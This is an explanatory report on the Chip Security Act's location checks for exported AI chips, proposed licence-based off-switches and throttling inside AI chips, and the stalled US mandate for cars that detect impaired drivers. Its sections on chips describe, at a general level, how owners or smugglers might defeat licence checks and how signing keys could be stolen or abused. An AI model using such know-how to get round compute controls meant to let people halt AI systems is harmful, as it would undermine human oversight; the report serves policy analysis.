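The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replied that it did not want backdoors, kill switches or spyware either. It argues that a software update could add ping-based location checks to existing chips, using the secure channels through which Nvidia's chips already prove their identity and configuration. The software would not reveal what a chip was computing and could not slow or stop the chip. Operators already collect data on each chip's temperature and power use, which can reveal more about a customer's work than a rough location does.

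This is a good answer to the charge that a location check is a kill switch, but the group overstates the bill's effect when it says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. Under the clause, nothing in the bill directs the Secretary to require one. The clause does not stop Nvidia from installing a kill switch, and the next few lines preserve all of the Secretary's other enforcement powers. A later Secretary might also claim that a kill switch is one of the stronger mechanisms that the bill allows but does not direct Commerce to require. A court might well reject that reading, but a sentence saying that Commerce "may not require" a kill switch would rule it out.

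The group also quotes Nvidia as conceding that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". The quotation leaves out the first word of Nvidia's sentence, "optional", which is the only part of Nvidia's test that a compulsory check would fail.

The group's assurances about privacy are also too strong. It says companies would keep the location data and tell the authorities only about credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But the bill lets Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. In the July 2025 draft, Commerce could demand this information only from holders of export licences or other authorisations. The 2026 amendment extends that to anyone involved in designing, making, selling or guarding the chips. Commerce doesn't have to keep the record, and it wouldn't be a live feed, but a foreign company could reasonably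 call it government tracking. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory because it could later help verify compliance with an international treaty on AI.

### Is it feasible, and who would lose sales?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had been more confident in private. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account.

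Other evidence supports Foster. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that location software is "technically feasible to develop", and reports working prototypes on the company's H100 chips. Trade associations wanted the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law took effect. The Action Fund called this a Catch-22, because the associations were opposing the deployment that would provide the proof. A staged introduction would have met both concerns. It is harder to establish whether the checks would work against people trying to cheat, since a prototype running on a cooperative owner's machine does not test this.

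The industry also resists for commercial reasons. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, warned that tracking could make American chip companies less competitive. If foreign buyers think Washington can watch or stop their chips, they may pay less for them or choose a Chinese supplier. This can happen even if the mechanism is perfectly secure, because sales depend on what buyers believe. The H20 summons showed how easily buyers can come to suspect this, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models gave them an example of Washington cutting buyers off.

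Supporters think the requirements could help American chip sales. If officials cannot tell where chips end up, they may block sales to whole regions where smuggling is common, which would also push buyers towards Chinese suppliers. With reliable checks, they could allow more exports. Under the 2026 amendment, Commerce would recommend where it could relax export controls for chips with security mechanisms, but would not have to relax them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says China cannot currently make enough chips to meet world demand. Buyers with no good alternative may accept tracking even if they dislike it, so the industry's warning will become more convincing as Chinese production grows. The bill allows for this by letting Commerce waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they put an undue burden on American competitiveness and enough foreign chips were available without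 them.

Chipmakers also have a less admirable motive, because they are paid for a chip wherever it ends up. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes David Sacks, then still at the White House, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". That is a reason to check the industry's claims carefully, but it does not make them false, and a remote kill switch would be dangerous regardless of Nvidia's motives.

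### Nvidia starts tracking, and the bill nears passage

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. *UNANIMOUS*, from the office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, gives the vote as 42–0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. Neither account suggests much opposition, and both could be right, since a committee can agree to a text by voice and then hold a recorded vote on sending the bill to the full House.

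Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Huizenga had prepared an amendment to the previous year's version in August 2025, but the measure did not become law (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, 2025). In July 2026 Beijing denounced a move to add three chip measures, including this one, as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill, but the two chambers still had to agree on a final text (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

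Nvidia had meanwhile built its own location tool, Fleet Intelligence. Announced in December 2025, it lets customers monitor their chips and prove the chips' location. It judges location from data that the servers report and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia made the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The records support Commerce Department audits, and the tool now covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

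It is now hard to argue that location checks are untested or that foreign customers will never accept them. But 100,000 chips is fewer than smugglers are thought to have taken to China in 2024 alone. A front company that buys servers and ships them to China may never describe itself as a cloud provider, so the new rule could miss the buyers that worry Congress most. The system Nvidia has announced also reports where chips are but does not disable them, which is consistent with the company's opposition to kill switches.

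The timing suggests that political pressure played a part. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was about to face questions in Congress about smuggling and the company's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm. Nvidia also said it had "confidence in Congress" to decide which chips it could sell to countries of concern and how many, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). That statement stops short of endorsing the Chip Security Act, but its tone is very different from that of the blog post.

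Huang appeared before Scott's committee on 3 December. Scott agreed the same day to attach the three chip measures to the defence bill, giving the last approval they needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act has a good chance of becoming law. If the Act keeps the deadlines in the June amendment, Commerce will have until about the end of 2027 to require the first checks, and up to four years from enactment to require anything stronger.

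## Proposed off-switches inside AI chips and whether they can be secured

The Chip Security Act would help officials locate a chip, but it would not stop the chip from running there. Some researchers want AI chips to stop working unless an authority keeps renewing the chips' permission to run. In the simplest design, offline licensing, a chip runs only while it holds a valid licence, a small file with a digital signature. The chip needs no network connection, because its owner can collect the licence on another computer and load it by hand.

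Two reports set out the idea in January 2024, after the Commerce Department had asked for technical ways to support its limits on chip exports. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues wrote one for RAND, a research organisation. The other, *Secure, Governable Chips* from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip if its firmware was out of date or it lacked a required licence.

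CNAS argued that this required neither secret monitoring of users nor insecure "back doors". The first claim is fair, since a chip can check a licence without reporting what it is computing. But an outside authority could still stop someone else's machine, and the owner could not opt out. Nvidia's complaint about consent therefore applies more strongly to licensing than to location checks.

### One licence cycle

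James Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a version that needs only new firmware. It works in five steps:

1. The chip's owner sends a regulator the chip's identity number, perhaps with its location and purpose. If the regulator approves, it issues a licence signed with its secret key. The licence names one chip, has its own serial number and grants an allowance, such as 10^15 clock cycles.
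2. When the chip starts, it checks that the licence names this chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key. It then records the serial number so that nobody can use the licence twice.
3. The chip counts down the allowance as it runs. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, 10^15 cycles last just under a week.
4. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it refuses to compute.
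5. The owner loads a new licence and the chip resumes. A regulator that wants to stop the chip simply declines to sign one.

Most of the licensing could be automatic, and an owner whose data centre has no outside connection could apply for a licence by email. Petrie would let chipmakers distribute the licences but not decide who gets them, because a company that sells chips has reasons not to refuse its customers.

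The scheme is weak as an emergency brake because a regulator cannot cancel a licence the chip has already loaded. If an AI system became dangerous on Monday, a chip with a new licence could run it until Sunday, or longer if the owner had saved up spare licences. Petrie suggests that regulators issue more licences only after an owner proves it has used its old ones. Even then, the delay could last days, whereas OpenAI allows itself 35 seconds to halt its own models. Licensing is better suited to stolen and smuggled chips, or to an operator who refuses to cooperate.

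### Why the chip stops when it loses contact

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) points out that a smuggled chip that relies on an order to stop might never receive one. Under offline licensing, a chip stops working unless it receives a new license, so losing contact with it has the same effect as refusing it a license.

If a storm or a cyberattack prevented licence renewals, honest owners' chips could also stop once their licences ran out. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. Longer licences make an accidental shutdown less likely but a deliberate one slower.

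A thief with one stolen key could stop a great many chips if their switches obey an "off" command. With licensing, chips shut off unless they have a valid licence. A thief who copied the regulator's key could defeat this switch by signing licences for smuggled chips, but could not cancel other people's licences or prevent the regulator from issuing more.

An attacker who wanted to stop honest owners' chips from working would have to destroy the regulator's key or cut off the supply of licences. Petrie warns that destroying every copy of the key would disable the chips permanently. The regulator therefore needs backups in several places, although each backup is another copy that could be stolen. The chipmaker's own key is a separate danger, because anyone who could use it to sign firmware could install a version that ignored licences or one that disabled the chip.

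A chip need not stop completely when its licence expires. In RAND's scheme, an unlicensed chip runs at 1% of its normal performance, according to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A smuggler would then need a hundred chips to do the work of one licensed chip. For an honest business that lost its licence by mistake, this would be almost as bad as a complete shutdown.

Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, argue that shutting down a whole chip harms unrelated work and creates a single point of failure, so they looked for parts of the memory system that could slow AI in particular. In simulations of an Nvidia A100 chip, shrinking one memory cache to an eighth of its size slowed a language model's reading of its prompt by up to 80% but had almost no effect on how fast it wrote its answer. Making the same cache eight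 times slower to respond cut the writing speed by 80%. Performance settled at its new level in well under a thousandth of a second.

Throttling would make a mistaken order less damaging, and it could give people time to investigate a model that was behaving oddly. But an operator could make up for an 80% cut by using five times as many chips, so the limit would have to apply to every chip the operator could use. Ma and Forzani also leave open who may trigger the throttling. If the order comes from outside the chip, the chip must verify it cryptographically, and somebody must protect the key.

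### Protecting the switch from the chip's owner

The blogger struct (2024) compared the RAND and CNAS proposals to digital rights management, which film and music companies use to restrict copying. In both cases, the person being restricted has the device and unlimited time to attack it. CNAS acknowledged that companies do not usually design commercial chip security to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Ansari cites SGX, Intel's system for isolating sensitive code inside a processor, as a cautionary example because researchers have repeatedly defeated it.

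Petrie's firmware version relies on security features that Nvidia's H100 chip already appears to have. He accepts that physical attacks could defeat it, but he aimed to make such attacks too expensive and unreliable to repeat on thousands of chips. That is a sensible standard, because training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips, so a laboratory would gain little by unlocking a few.

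The proposed embedded off-switch is meant to be much harder to remove. It would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each would control a simple but essential operation, such as addition or data routing, and would stop it from running without a recent licence. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them, whereas attackers usually need to find only one weakness.

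Each block would generate a new random number and accept only a licence signed for that number, so licences could not be reused. The blocks would hold only a public key, so the chip would contain no secret worth extracting. But their allowance would return to zero whenever the power went off, so a data centre that lost electricity and its network connection in the same storm could not restart until new licences arrived.

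The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a "guarantee processor" that would monitor an AI chip's work and enforce rules, such as a cap on the computation in a training run. A secure enclosure would protect the hardware. For some purposes the enclosure would only need to show inspectors that someone had opened it, while for others it would permanently disable the chip before an intruder could bypass the rules.

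The rules could change after the sale if enough of the parties named in advance agreed. Regulators would like that, since nobody knows what AI rules will be needed in five years, but a buyer might not, because the machine could later block work that was permitted when it was bought. The updates could even change the procedure for approving later updates. Petrie and Aarne want the design to be open source so that outsiders can look for backdoors, but a buyer cannot learn from an inspection which rules the other parties will adopt.

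Neither design is clearly more secure. Ansari observes that a single guarantee processor is easier to enclose but creates a single point of failure, while scattered blocks avoid that problem but have no protective boundary. He considers hardware off-switches technically plausible but notes that they lack working prototypes.

Ansari also argues that hardware controls should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspections do, because no chip can be perfectly tamper-proof. That would work well in a data centre that inspectors visit, but it would do little about smuggled chips, the main reason for wanting a licence, because inspectors wouldn't know where to find them.

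### The Clipper chip and later failures

Critics of chip controls often draw on an older dispute over exceptional access, arrangements that let the authorities read encrypted messages that are closed to everyone else. The US government planned to divide a copy of the key for each Clipper chip, which was meant for telephones, between the National Institute of Standards and Technology and a branch of the Treasury, so that investigators would need both halves. O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) recount in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that worries about privacy and technical weaknesses kept the chip from wide adoption. They expect any similar-sounding proposal to meet the same suspicion.

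The flaw Blaze found in the Clipper chip let users shut the government out. An equivalent flaw in an AI chip would let its owner keep computing without a licence, so Clipper is a reasonable warning that people will evade a government control.

Harold Abelson and fourteen other security specialists made the best-known case against exceptional access in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015). They objected that it would require keeping keys that should be deleted, so one theft could expose years of old messages. This objection does not apply to licensing, because a stolen licence key cannot decrypt anything.

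Their other arguments also apply well to off-switches in chips. They warned that extra access features make a system more complex and therefore more likely to contain mistakes. A mistake in a chip's licence check could stop a legitimate chip from working. They expected stored keys to attract criminals and foreign spies. They also asked what would happen when many governments each demanded access, a question that is even harder to answer when access includes the power to switch off another country's computers.

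The Salt Typhoon intrusions showed that the worry about spies was realistic. US law requires telephone companies to be able to conduct court-ordered wiretaps. In November 2024 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several companies and copied information subject to such orders. The case shows that large companies with strong reasons to protect a wiretap system can fail to do so. It does not prove that a legally required feature let the hackers in, because they seem to have reached the wiretap systems after getting in by other routes.

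An authority that licensed AI chips would hold less sensitive data than a wiretap system does. The most sensitive would probably be its records of who owned which chips and where they were. The greater danger is that an intruder might secretly sign licences for smuggled chips, or disable the service so that nobody could renew a licence. A regulator could keep its signing key on an isolated computer and issue licences in weekly batches, whereas a telephone company must be ready to start a wiretap whenever a court orders one. The signing key would therefore be easier to protect than a wiretap system, but far more equipment would depend on it.

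The closest precedent is a limit Nvidia built into the RTX 3060, a graphics card it began selling in February 2021. The card cut its speed roughly in half when it detected that the owner was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia wanted to keep the cards available for gamers. Within weeks the company accidentally released driver software that removed the limit in some configurations, and by 2022 independent mining software had restored full speed on Nvidia's limited cards.

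Petrie thinks licensing would be simpler to build than the mining limit, because the chip would only count cycles and would not have to recognise what kind of work it was doing. Disguising the work would therefore not help an evader. But the accidental release is relevant to any firmware licence, because the driver was a genuine Nvidia product and a signature check would have accepted it. Petrie notes that one flawed firmware release could remain exploitable indefinitely on chips whose owners did not install later updates. The episode also shows how strong the motive to evade can be, and an AI chip is worth many times more than a graphics card.

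### Sharing the signing key

One remedy for theft and abuse is to divide the power to sign licences. Suppose five independent organisations each hold a key, and a chip accepts a licence with any three of their signatures. If an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each holder, the chance of compromising at least three is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single holder.

Sharing can also protect honest owners. If each holder is unavailable 5% of the time, renewal fails only when at least three are unavailable at once, so the chance is again 0.12%. The figures change sharply with the number of signatures required:

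| Who must sign | Attacker can issue licences | Honest renewal fails |
|---|---|---|
| One sole holder | 5% | 5% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Any 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| All 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Petrie has suggested requiring signatures from perhaps two thirds of the approved regulators, which would mean four if there were five regulators. Ansari reports another proposal that would require signatures from all, or a majority, of a chosen set of governments. Requiring all of them to sign would make a licence almost impossible to forge, but any one government could stop the chips by refusing. Short absences among the signers would matter less than the table implies, because owners could renew their licences before they expired.

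These results depend on the holders failing independently, which they might not do if they all buy the same secure hardware or use the same software. If there is a 1% chance that one shared flaw exposes all five keys, the chance that an attacker can sign rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%, nearly all of it from the shared flaw. Adding more holders with the same equipment would barely reduce that chance.

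Legal power can undo the gain completely. If one government can give orders to three of the five holders, it can issue licences alone, however hard each holder is to hack. It can also block licences, because the other two holders cannot provide three signatures. Clipper had this weakness because both agencies meant to hold its keys belonged to the executive branch of the same government. Five American companies would be little better, given how quickly Anthropic withdrew its models worldwide after the Commerce Department's order in June.

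Holders in different countries would be harder for one government to control. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect the technology's most distinctive advantages to be in international governance. But countries independent enough to resist each other's orders may also fail to agree in a crisis. A chip cannot distinguish a diplomatic dispute from a network failure, so its licence runs out in either case.

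Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because many states will not accept a switch that gives others leverage over them. Researchers have proposed spreading the authority across jurisdictions but have not worked out in detail how this would work. Ansari knows of no prototype for a related idea, in which several parties must approve a training run before it starts. It is still unclear how such a system should treat a party that does not respond.

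Sharing the licence key also achieves little if one company can replace the firmware that checks it. In Petrie's firmware version, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so the chipmaker could override all five regulators by signing new firmware. The embedded design avoids this by building the public key permanently into the circuit. Nobody could then change the public key if the licence key were stolen, although using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage.

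### Cost, time and the chips already in use

The security blocks would add little to the cost of a chip's hardware. Petrie estimates that each block needs at most 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Chipmakers would also have to fit the blocks into a crowded design and test them, since a faulty block could stop a legitimate chip. Petrie and Aarne guess only roughly how much extra cost developers would tolerate for the guarantee processor: 1–2% in typical cases, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with high-level support. They do not estimate the processor's actual cost.

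Reliability could cost more than transistors. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alarms from a protective enclosure would cause trouble in a large cluster. If each chip's enclosure gave one false alarm every hundred years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. These would be a nuisance if they only paused the chip, but a serious expense if the enclosure destroyed it.

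Chipmakers have little commercial reason to accept these costs. CNAS suggested rewarding them with access to export markets that they would otherwise lose. RAND cited Intel On Demand, which let customers pay to unlock features already in a processor, as evidence that licensed hardware could be commercially viable. Intel has been winding the programme down, according to *Intel quietly kills controversial software defined silicon initiative* in Tom's Hardware. Intel may have reasons other than commercial viability, but the precedent is weaker than it looked in 2024.

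Petrie estimated in 2024 that a chipmaker could build a firmware proof of concept in three months and deploy a licensing system within a year. CNAS expected leading firms to need 18 months to four years to develop properly secured hardware. New chips would then have to replace the old ones. Petrie and Aarne estimated that the whole transition would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, from the start of serious work until older chips no longer matter for frontier AI. If that work began in January 2027, the transition would end between the second half of 2030 and the end of 2034.

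Until then, most of the world's AI computing power would have no such switch. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to particular companies and attributes another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners.

A firmware update could bring some existing chips into the system. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment in future export applications. The owners most likely to install it are those regulators worry about least, because neither incentive would influence someone who had bought smuggled chips and had no warranty to lose.

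*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) accepts that older chips will escape control for a long time but compares hardware governance to door locks, which are worth having even though they do not stop every burglar. This is a good answer to the objection that a determined state could defeat the switch. It is less persuasive about honest owners, because they would need a regulator's signature every week to keep using their chips, and householders need no such approval to open their own doors.

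Treaty proposals rely more on inspectors than on switches inside chips. Of the eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors, four include kill switches, and three include offline licensing. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be enough to gather the chips in monitored facilities, where an operator could cut the power to all of them from one point. Inspectors could do this with existing chips, but only those that owners had declared or somebody had found.

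## Cars that can refuse to drive or be stopped remotely

Off-switches inside AI chips are still only proposals, but Congress ordered a form of built-in disablement for cars in 2021. Under Section 24220 of that year's infrastructure law, regulators must require new passenger cars to have equipment that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. Opponents call this a kill switch and have repeatedly tried to defund or repeal it. Five years later, regulators have not written the rule. Lenders have fitted cars with switches that do work remotely, and hackers and a Norwegian transit company have shown that other vehicles can also be stopped from a distance.

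### What Section 24220 requires

The section came from the HALT Drunk Driving Act, named after a Michigan family who lost five members to a drunk driver in Kentucky in January 2019. It directs the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, to write a standard for new passenger vehicles. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), the agency's latest report to Congress, quotes the definition of the equipment. A carmaker could meet it in three ways:

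- monitor the driver's performance passively, to "accurately identify whether that driver may be impaired"
- detect, passively and accurately, whether the driver's blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit, 0.08 grams per decilitre
- combine the two

In each case the system must also "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation" when it detects a problem. "Passively" means the driver does not have to do anything, which rules out the breathalysers that many states make convicted drunk drivers blow into before their cars will start. Regulators could choose sensors that sample the cabin air, fingertip readers, or cameras that follow the driver's eyes and head.

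The word "limit" allows measures milder than preventing a car from starting. A speed cap would probably qualify, and some diesel engines already do something similar by cutting their own power after an emissions fault. A warning light alone would not qualify, because it neither prevents nor limits driving. The section does not provide an emergency override, so NHTSA would have to decide whether someone who has been drinking could still drive away from a wildfire.

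An automatic rule inside the car would make the decision. The definition does not require a network connection, a message to the police or a way for anyone outside the car to send a command. Many opponents have described a different system. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, wrote that cars could "be controlled by the government", and the Ron Paul Institute's *US House of Representatives Refuses to Kill the Automobile 'Kill Switch' Mandate* (2026) wrongly asserts that the law empowers the government to disable vehicles remotely. By July 2026 the claim had spread so widely on social media that Consumer Reports, in *No, Your Car Isn't Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027*, and Hughes (2026), in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, set out to correct it.

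Supporters sometimes overstate their case as well. Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), which campaigned for the law, lists things the law does not authorise, including remote shutdown by the police, location tracking and the sale of drivers' data (MADD (2026)). The list is accurate, but the law does not forbid them either. It would not stop a carmaker from storing the detector's readings or connecting it to the modem that many new cars already have. Chris Swonger, whose liquor industry lobby, the Distilled Spirits Council, supports the law, went further and said "there is no sharing of data". Nobody can know that until NHTSA writes the standard. The agency could settle much of the argument by requiring the detector to work offline and delete its readings.

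### The missed deadline

Congress gave NHTSA three years, until 15 November 2024, to issue a final rule. In January 2024 NHTSA published *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), an advance notice in which it asked for the information it would need to draft a standard. The agency received more than 3,000 distinct comments. The deadline passed without even a proposed rule. Two Democrats in Congress, Dingell and Lujan (2025), complained about this in a letter to the agency in September 2025.

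The law allows an extension of up to three years, to November 2027, if a standard cannot yet meet the general legal requirements for car safety rules. While the standard is late, NHTSA must report to Congress at least once a year on the reasons for the delay and the expected timetable. It reported in December 2024 and next in February 2026, fourteen months later. The 2026 report has a heading for the timetable but gives no date. NHTSA's *Bipartisan Infrastructure Law*, a summary of the agency's duties, covers the possibility that the standard will still be unfinished after ten years.

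NHTSA's main reason for the delay is that the equipment is not ready. Two reviews it published in 2024 found no product on the market that detects alcohol impairment both accurately and passively. The agency has worked with carmakers since 2008 on breath and touch sensors, and some states have tried an early breath sensor in their own vehicles, but the driver has to blow toward it. Driver-facing cameras are increasingly common, but NHTSA found that most are designed to detect drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness.

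MADD's *Anti-Drunk Driving Technology Will Save Lives* (2026) contradicts this, stating that the technology "already exists today". MADD and NHTSA are partly talking about different things. MADD's Stephanie Manning said the group had seen many types of technology that could solve the problem, but that carmakers had not deployed them as it would like. NHTSA needs a system that works in cars sold to the public, on every kind of driver, without the driver having to do anything. NHTSA has the better evidence on that narrower question. A bill in Congress that offers a $45 million prize for the first consumer-ready system also suggests that nobody has one yet.

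Testing is also difficult. A federal safety standard must be objective enough for a manufacturer to know in advance whether its car will pass, and inspectors cannot practically test cars with volunteers kept at a blood alcohol level of exactly 0.08 percent. NHTSA has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath. It has no comparable device for testing camera systems, which would require a repeatable way to imitate a drunk person's face and driving.

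The agency also has to decide what the car should do. Keeping a parked car from moving is fairly safe, but stopping one in a traffic lane could cause the kind of crash the law aims to prevent. Even supporters expect a decision no earlier than 2027, according to Associated Press' *Mandatory driver impairment sensors clear a funding hurdle, but are they ready?* Carmakers would then have two or three years to install the equipment, so the earliest realistic date is about 2029. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026) noted in October 2026 that NHTSA had still issued no regulations.

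### Attempts to defund or repeal the rule

Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, has twice asked the House to deny NHTSA the money to carry out Section 24220. The House rejected his amendment 229 to 201 in November 2023, according to The Federalist's *House Republicans Help Dems Preserve 'Kill Switch' Mandate* (2023). The majority included 210 Democrats, so 19 Republicans must have joined them. His second attempt, on 22 January 2026, failed 268 to 164. Carscoops' *Congress Keeps Car Kill Switch Alive* reports that 57 Republicans opposed it and only four Democrats supported it.

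The number of Republicans voting to keep the mandate had tripled, though this may not mean they had come to like it. Each amendment was attached to a much larger spending bill, which members may have been reluctant to disturb. The January bill passed by 341 to 88. The House Democratic Whip's summary, *H.R. 7148* (2026), describes Massie's amendment as targeting requirements "enabling or supporting vehicle 'kill switch' technology", although the statute does not require a remote switch.

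Opponents then looked for other bills to amend. In April Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, offered a one-sentence repeal as an amendment to a bill on foreign intelligence surveillance (Roy (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27*). Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, drafted the same repeal for a transport bill in May (Burlison (2026)). Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, has a separate repeal bill, the No Kill Switches in Cars Act, and was still pressing for it on grounds of privacy and cost in July, as McGreevy (2026) reported in *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'*

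They had more success in the House Appropriations Committee. In early June it adopted an amendment from two Republicans, Michael Cloud and Celeste Maloy, and a Democrat, Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, that would deny money for the rule and let the Transportation Secretary study the technology instead. The committee then approved the transport and housing budget by 34 votes to 27, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving 'Kill Switch'* (2026). That vote covered the entire bill, so it does not measure support for the amendment. Section 24220 would stay in force, and a spending restriction normally lasts only as long as the budget it belongs to. The restriction could still cause real delay, because the regulator would have no money to write the rule.

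### The arguments about an automatic switch

Massie's own objection was that even a dashboard acting alone, without remote control, could be "your judge, your jury, and your executioner". He imagined a mother who swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbour's pet, and whose car then shuts down because it has classed her as drunk. This is a better argument than the one about government control, because the definition allows a system to judge a driver by how she drives, and the section gives her no way to contest the result.

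The example is a valid objection to only some designs. A breath or touch sensor would measure the mother's alcohol level, not her steering. A camera system that relied partly on swerving could wrongly classify her as impaired, but it would stop her car in the middle of a snowstorm only if NHTSA approved a standard that allowed this, and the agency has already identified sudden stops as a hazard. His point about having no appeal is harder to answer, because she has nobody to call if the system wrongly prevents her from starting the car.

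The civil-liberties objection is more about monitoring drivers than stopping cars. McKinnon (2026) reports in *Roy Pushes FISA Amendment to Kill Biden-Era Car Surveillance Mandate* that Roy argued the mandate "enables round-the-clock monitoring of Americans in their own cars" and threatens the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. Perry warned in *Congressman Scott Perry Introduces the No Kill Switches in Cars Act* that the switches could track people without a warrant. However, Streetsblog USA's *Experts Urge Feds to Get Impaired Driving Tech Right* (2024) states that driver-monitoring cameras generally act as sensors and do not store images, and that cars already contain plenty of other data-collecting equipment.

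That reply describes present products, and the next generation could differ. The fact that cars already gather a lot of data is not much comfort either. But if a detector deleted each reading within seconds, the police would have no readings to request, so the privacy problem has a technical remedy. NHTSA asked for advice on this in 2024, and MADD has offered to work with any member of Congress on stronger protections. Roy and Perry want repeal, which would remove both the monitoring and any chance of it preventing the deaths.

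Drunk-driving deaths are the reason for the law. In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes in which at least one driver was at or over the legal alcohol limit, about 30% of the country's road deaths. According to MADD, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, estimates that the technology would save more than 10,000 lives a year once fully in use. Distillery Trail's *Infrastructure Bill Requires Technology to End Drunk Driving by 2026* quotes an earlier IIHS estimate of more than 9,400.

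Saving 10,000 lives would mean preventing roughly four in five of the drunk-driving deaths in 2023. The equipment would have to be in nearly every car and catch nearly every drunk driver. The law covers only new cars, so the benefit would grow slowly as people replaced old ones. Even saving 2,000 lives would be a large gain for a single safety rule.

IIHS urged NHTSA in March 2024 to move faster. IIHS has since announced that features addressing impaired driving and other risky behaviour will count towards its highest safety award by 2030. Carmakers advertise these awards, so some may fit detectors before any law requires them to. A voluntary system would also avoid the complaint about consent, though the buyers who most need it may be the least likely to choose it.

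### How many sober drivers would be stopped

Carmakers have focused on reliability. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, told NHTSA in 2024 that even one false alarm per 10,000 trips could prevent thousands of unimpaired people from driving each day. NHTSA makes a similar point about a system that is right 99.9% of the time.

The agency estimates that people in the United States make 227 billion driving trips a year, or about 622 million a day. If the system wrongly stopped a sober driver on 0.1% of those trips, it would cause about 622,000 false stops a day, or 227 million a year. Someone who made 1,000 trips a year would be wrongly stopped about once a year.

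Drunk driving is much rarer than that suggests it would need to be. NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, or about 348,000 a day. That is roughly one trip in 1,800. A system with a 0.1% error rate would catch nearly all of these drivers, but it would stop almost twice as many sober ones, so about 64% of the people it stopped would be sober. The result changes quickly as the error rate falls:

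| False alarms | Sober drivers stopped per day | Sober drivers stopped per year | Share of all stops that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 trips | 622,000 | 227 million | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000 trips | 62,000 | 23 million | 15% |
| 1 in 100,000 trips | 6,200 | 2.3 million | 2% |

These figures assume that every car has a detector, that the detector catches nearly every impaired driver, and that each episode of drunk driving is one trip. In the first year or two, when few cars had a detector, the daily totals would be far smaller, but the shares would be about the same.

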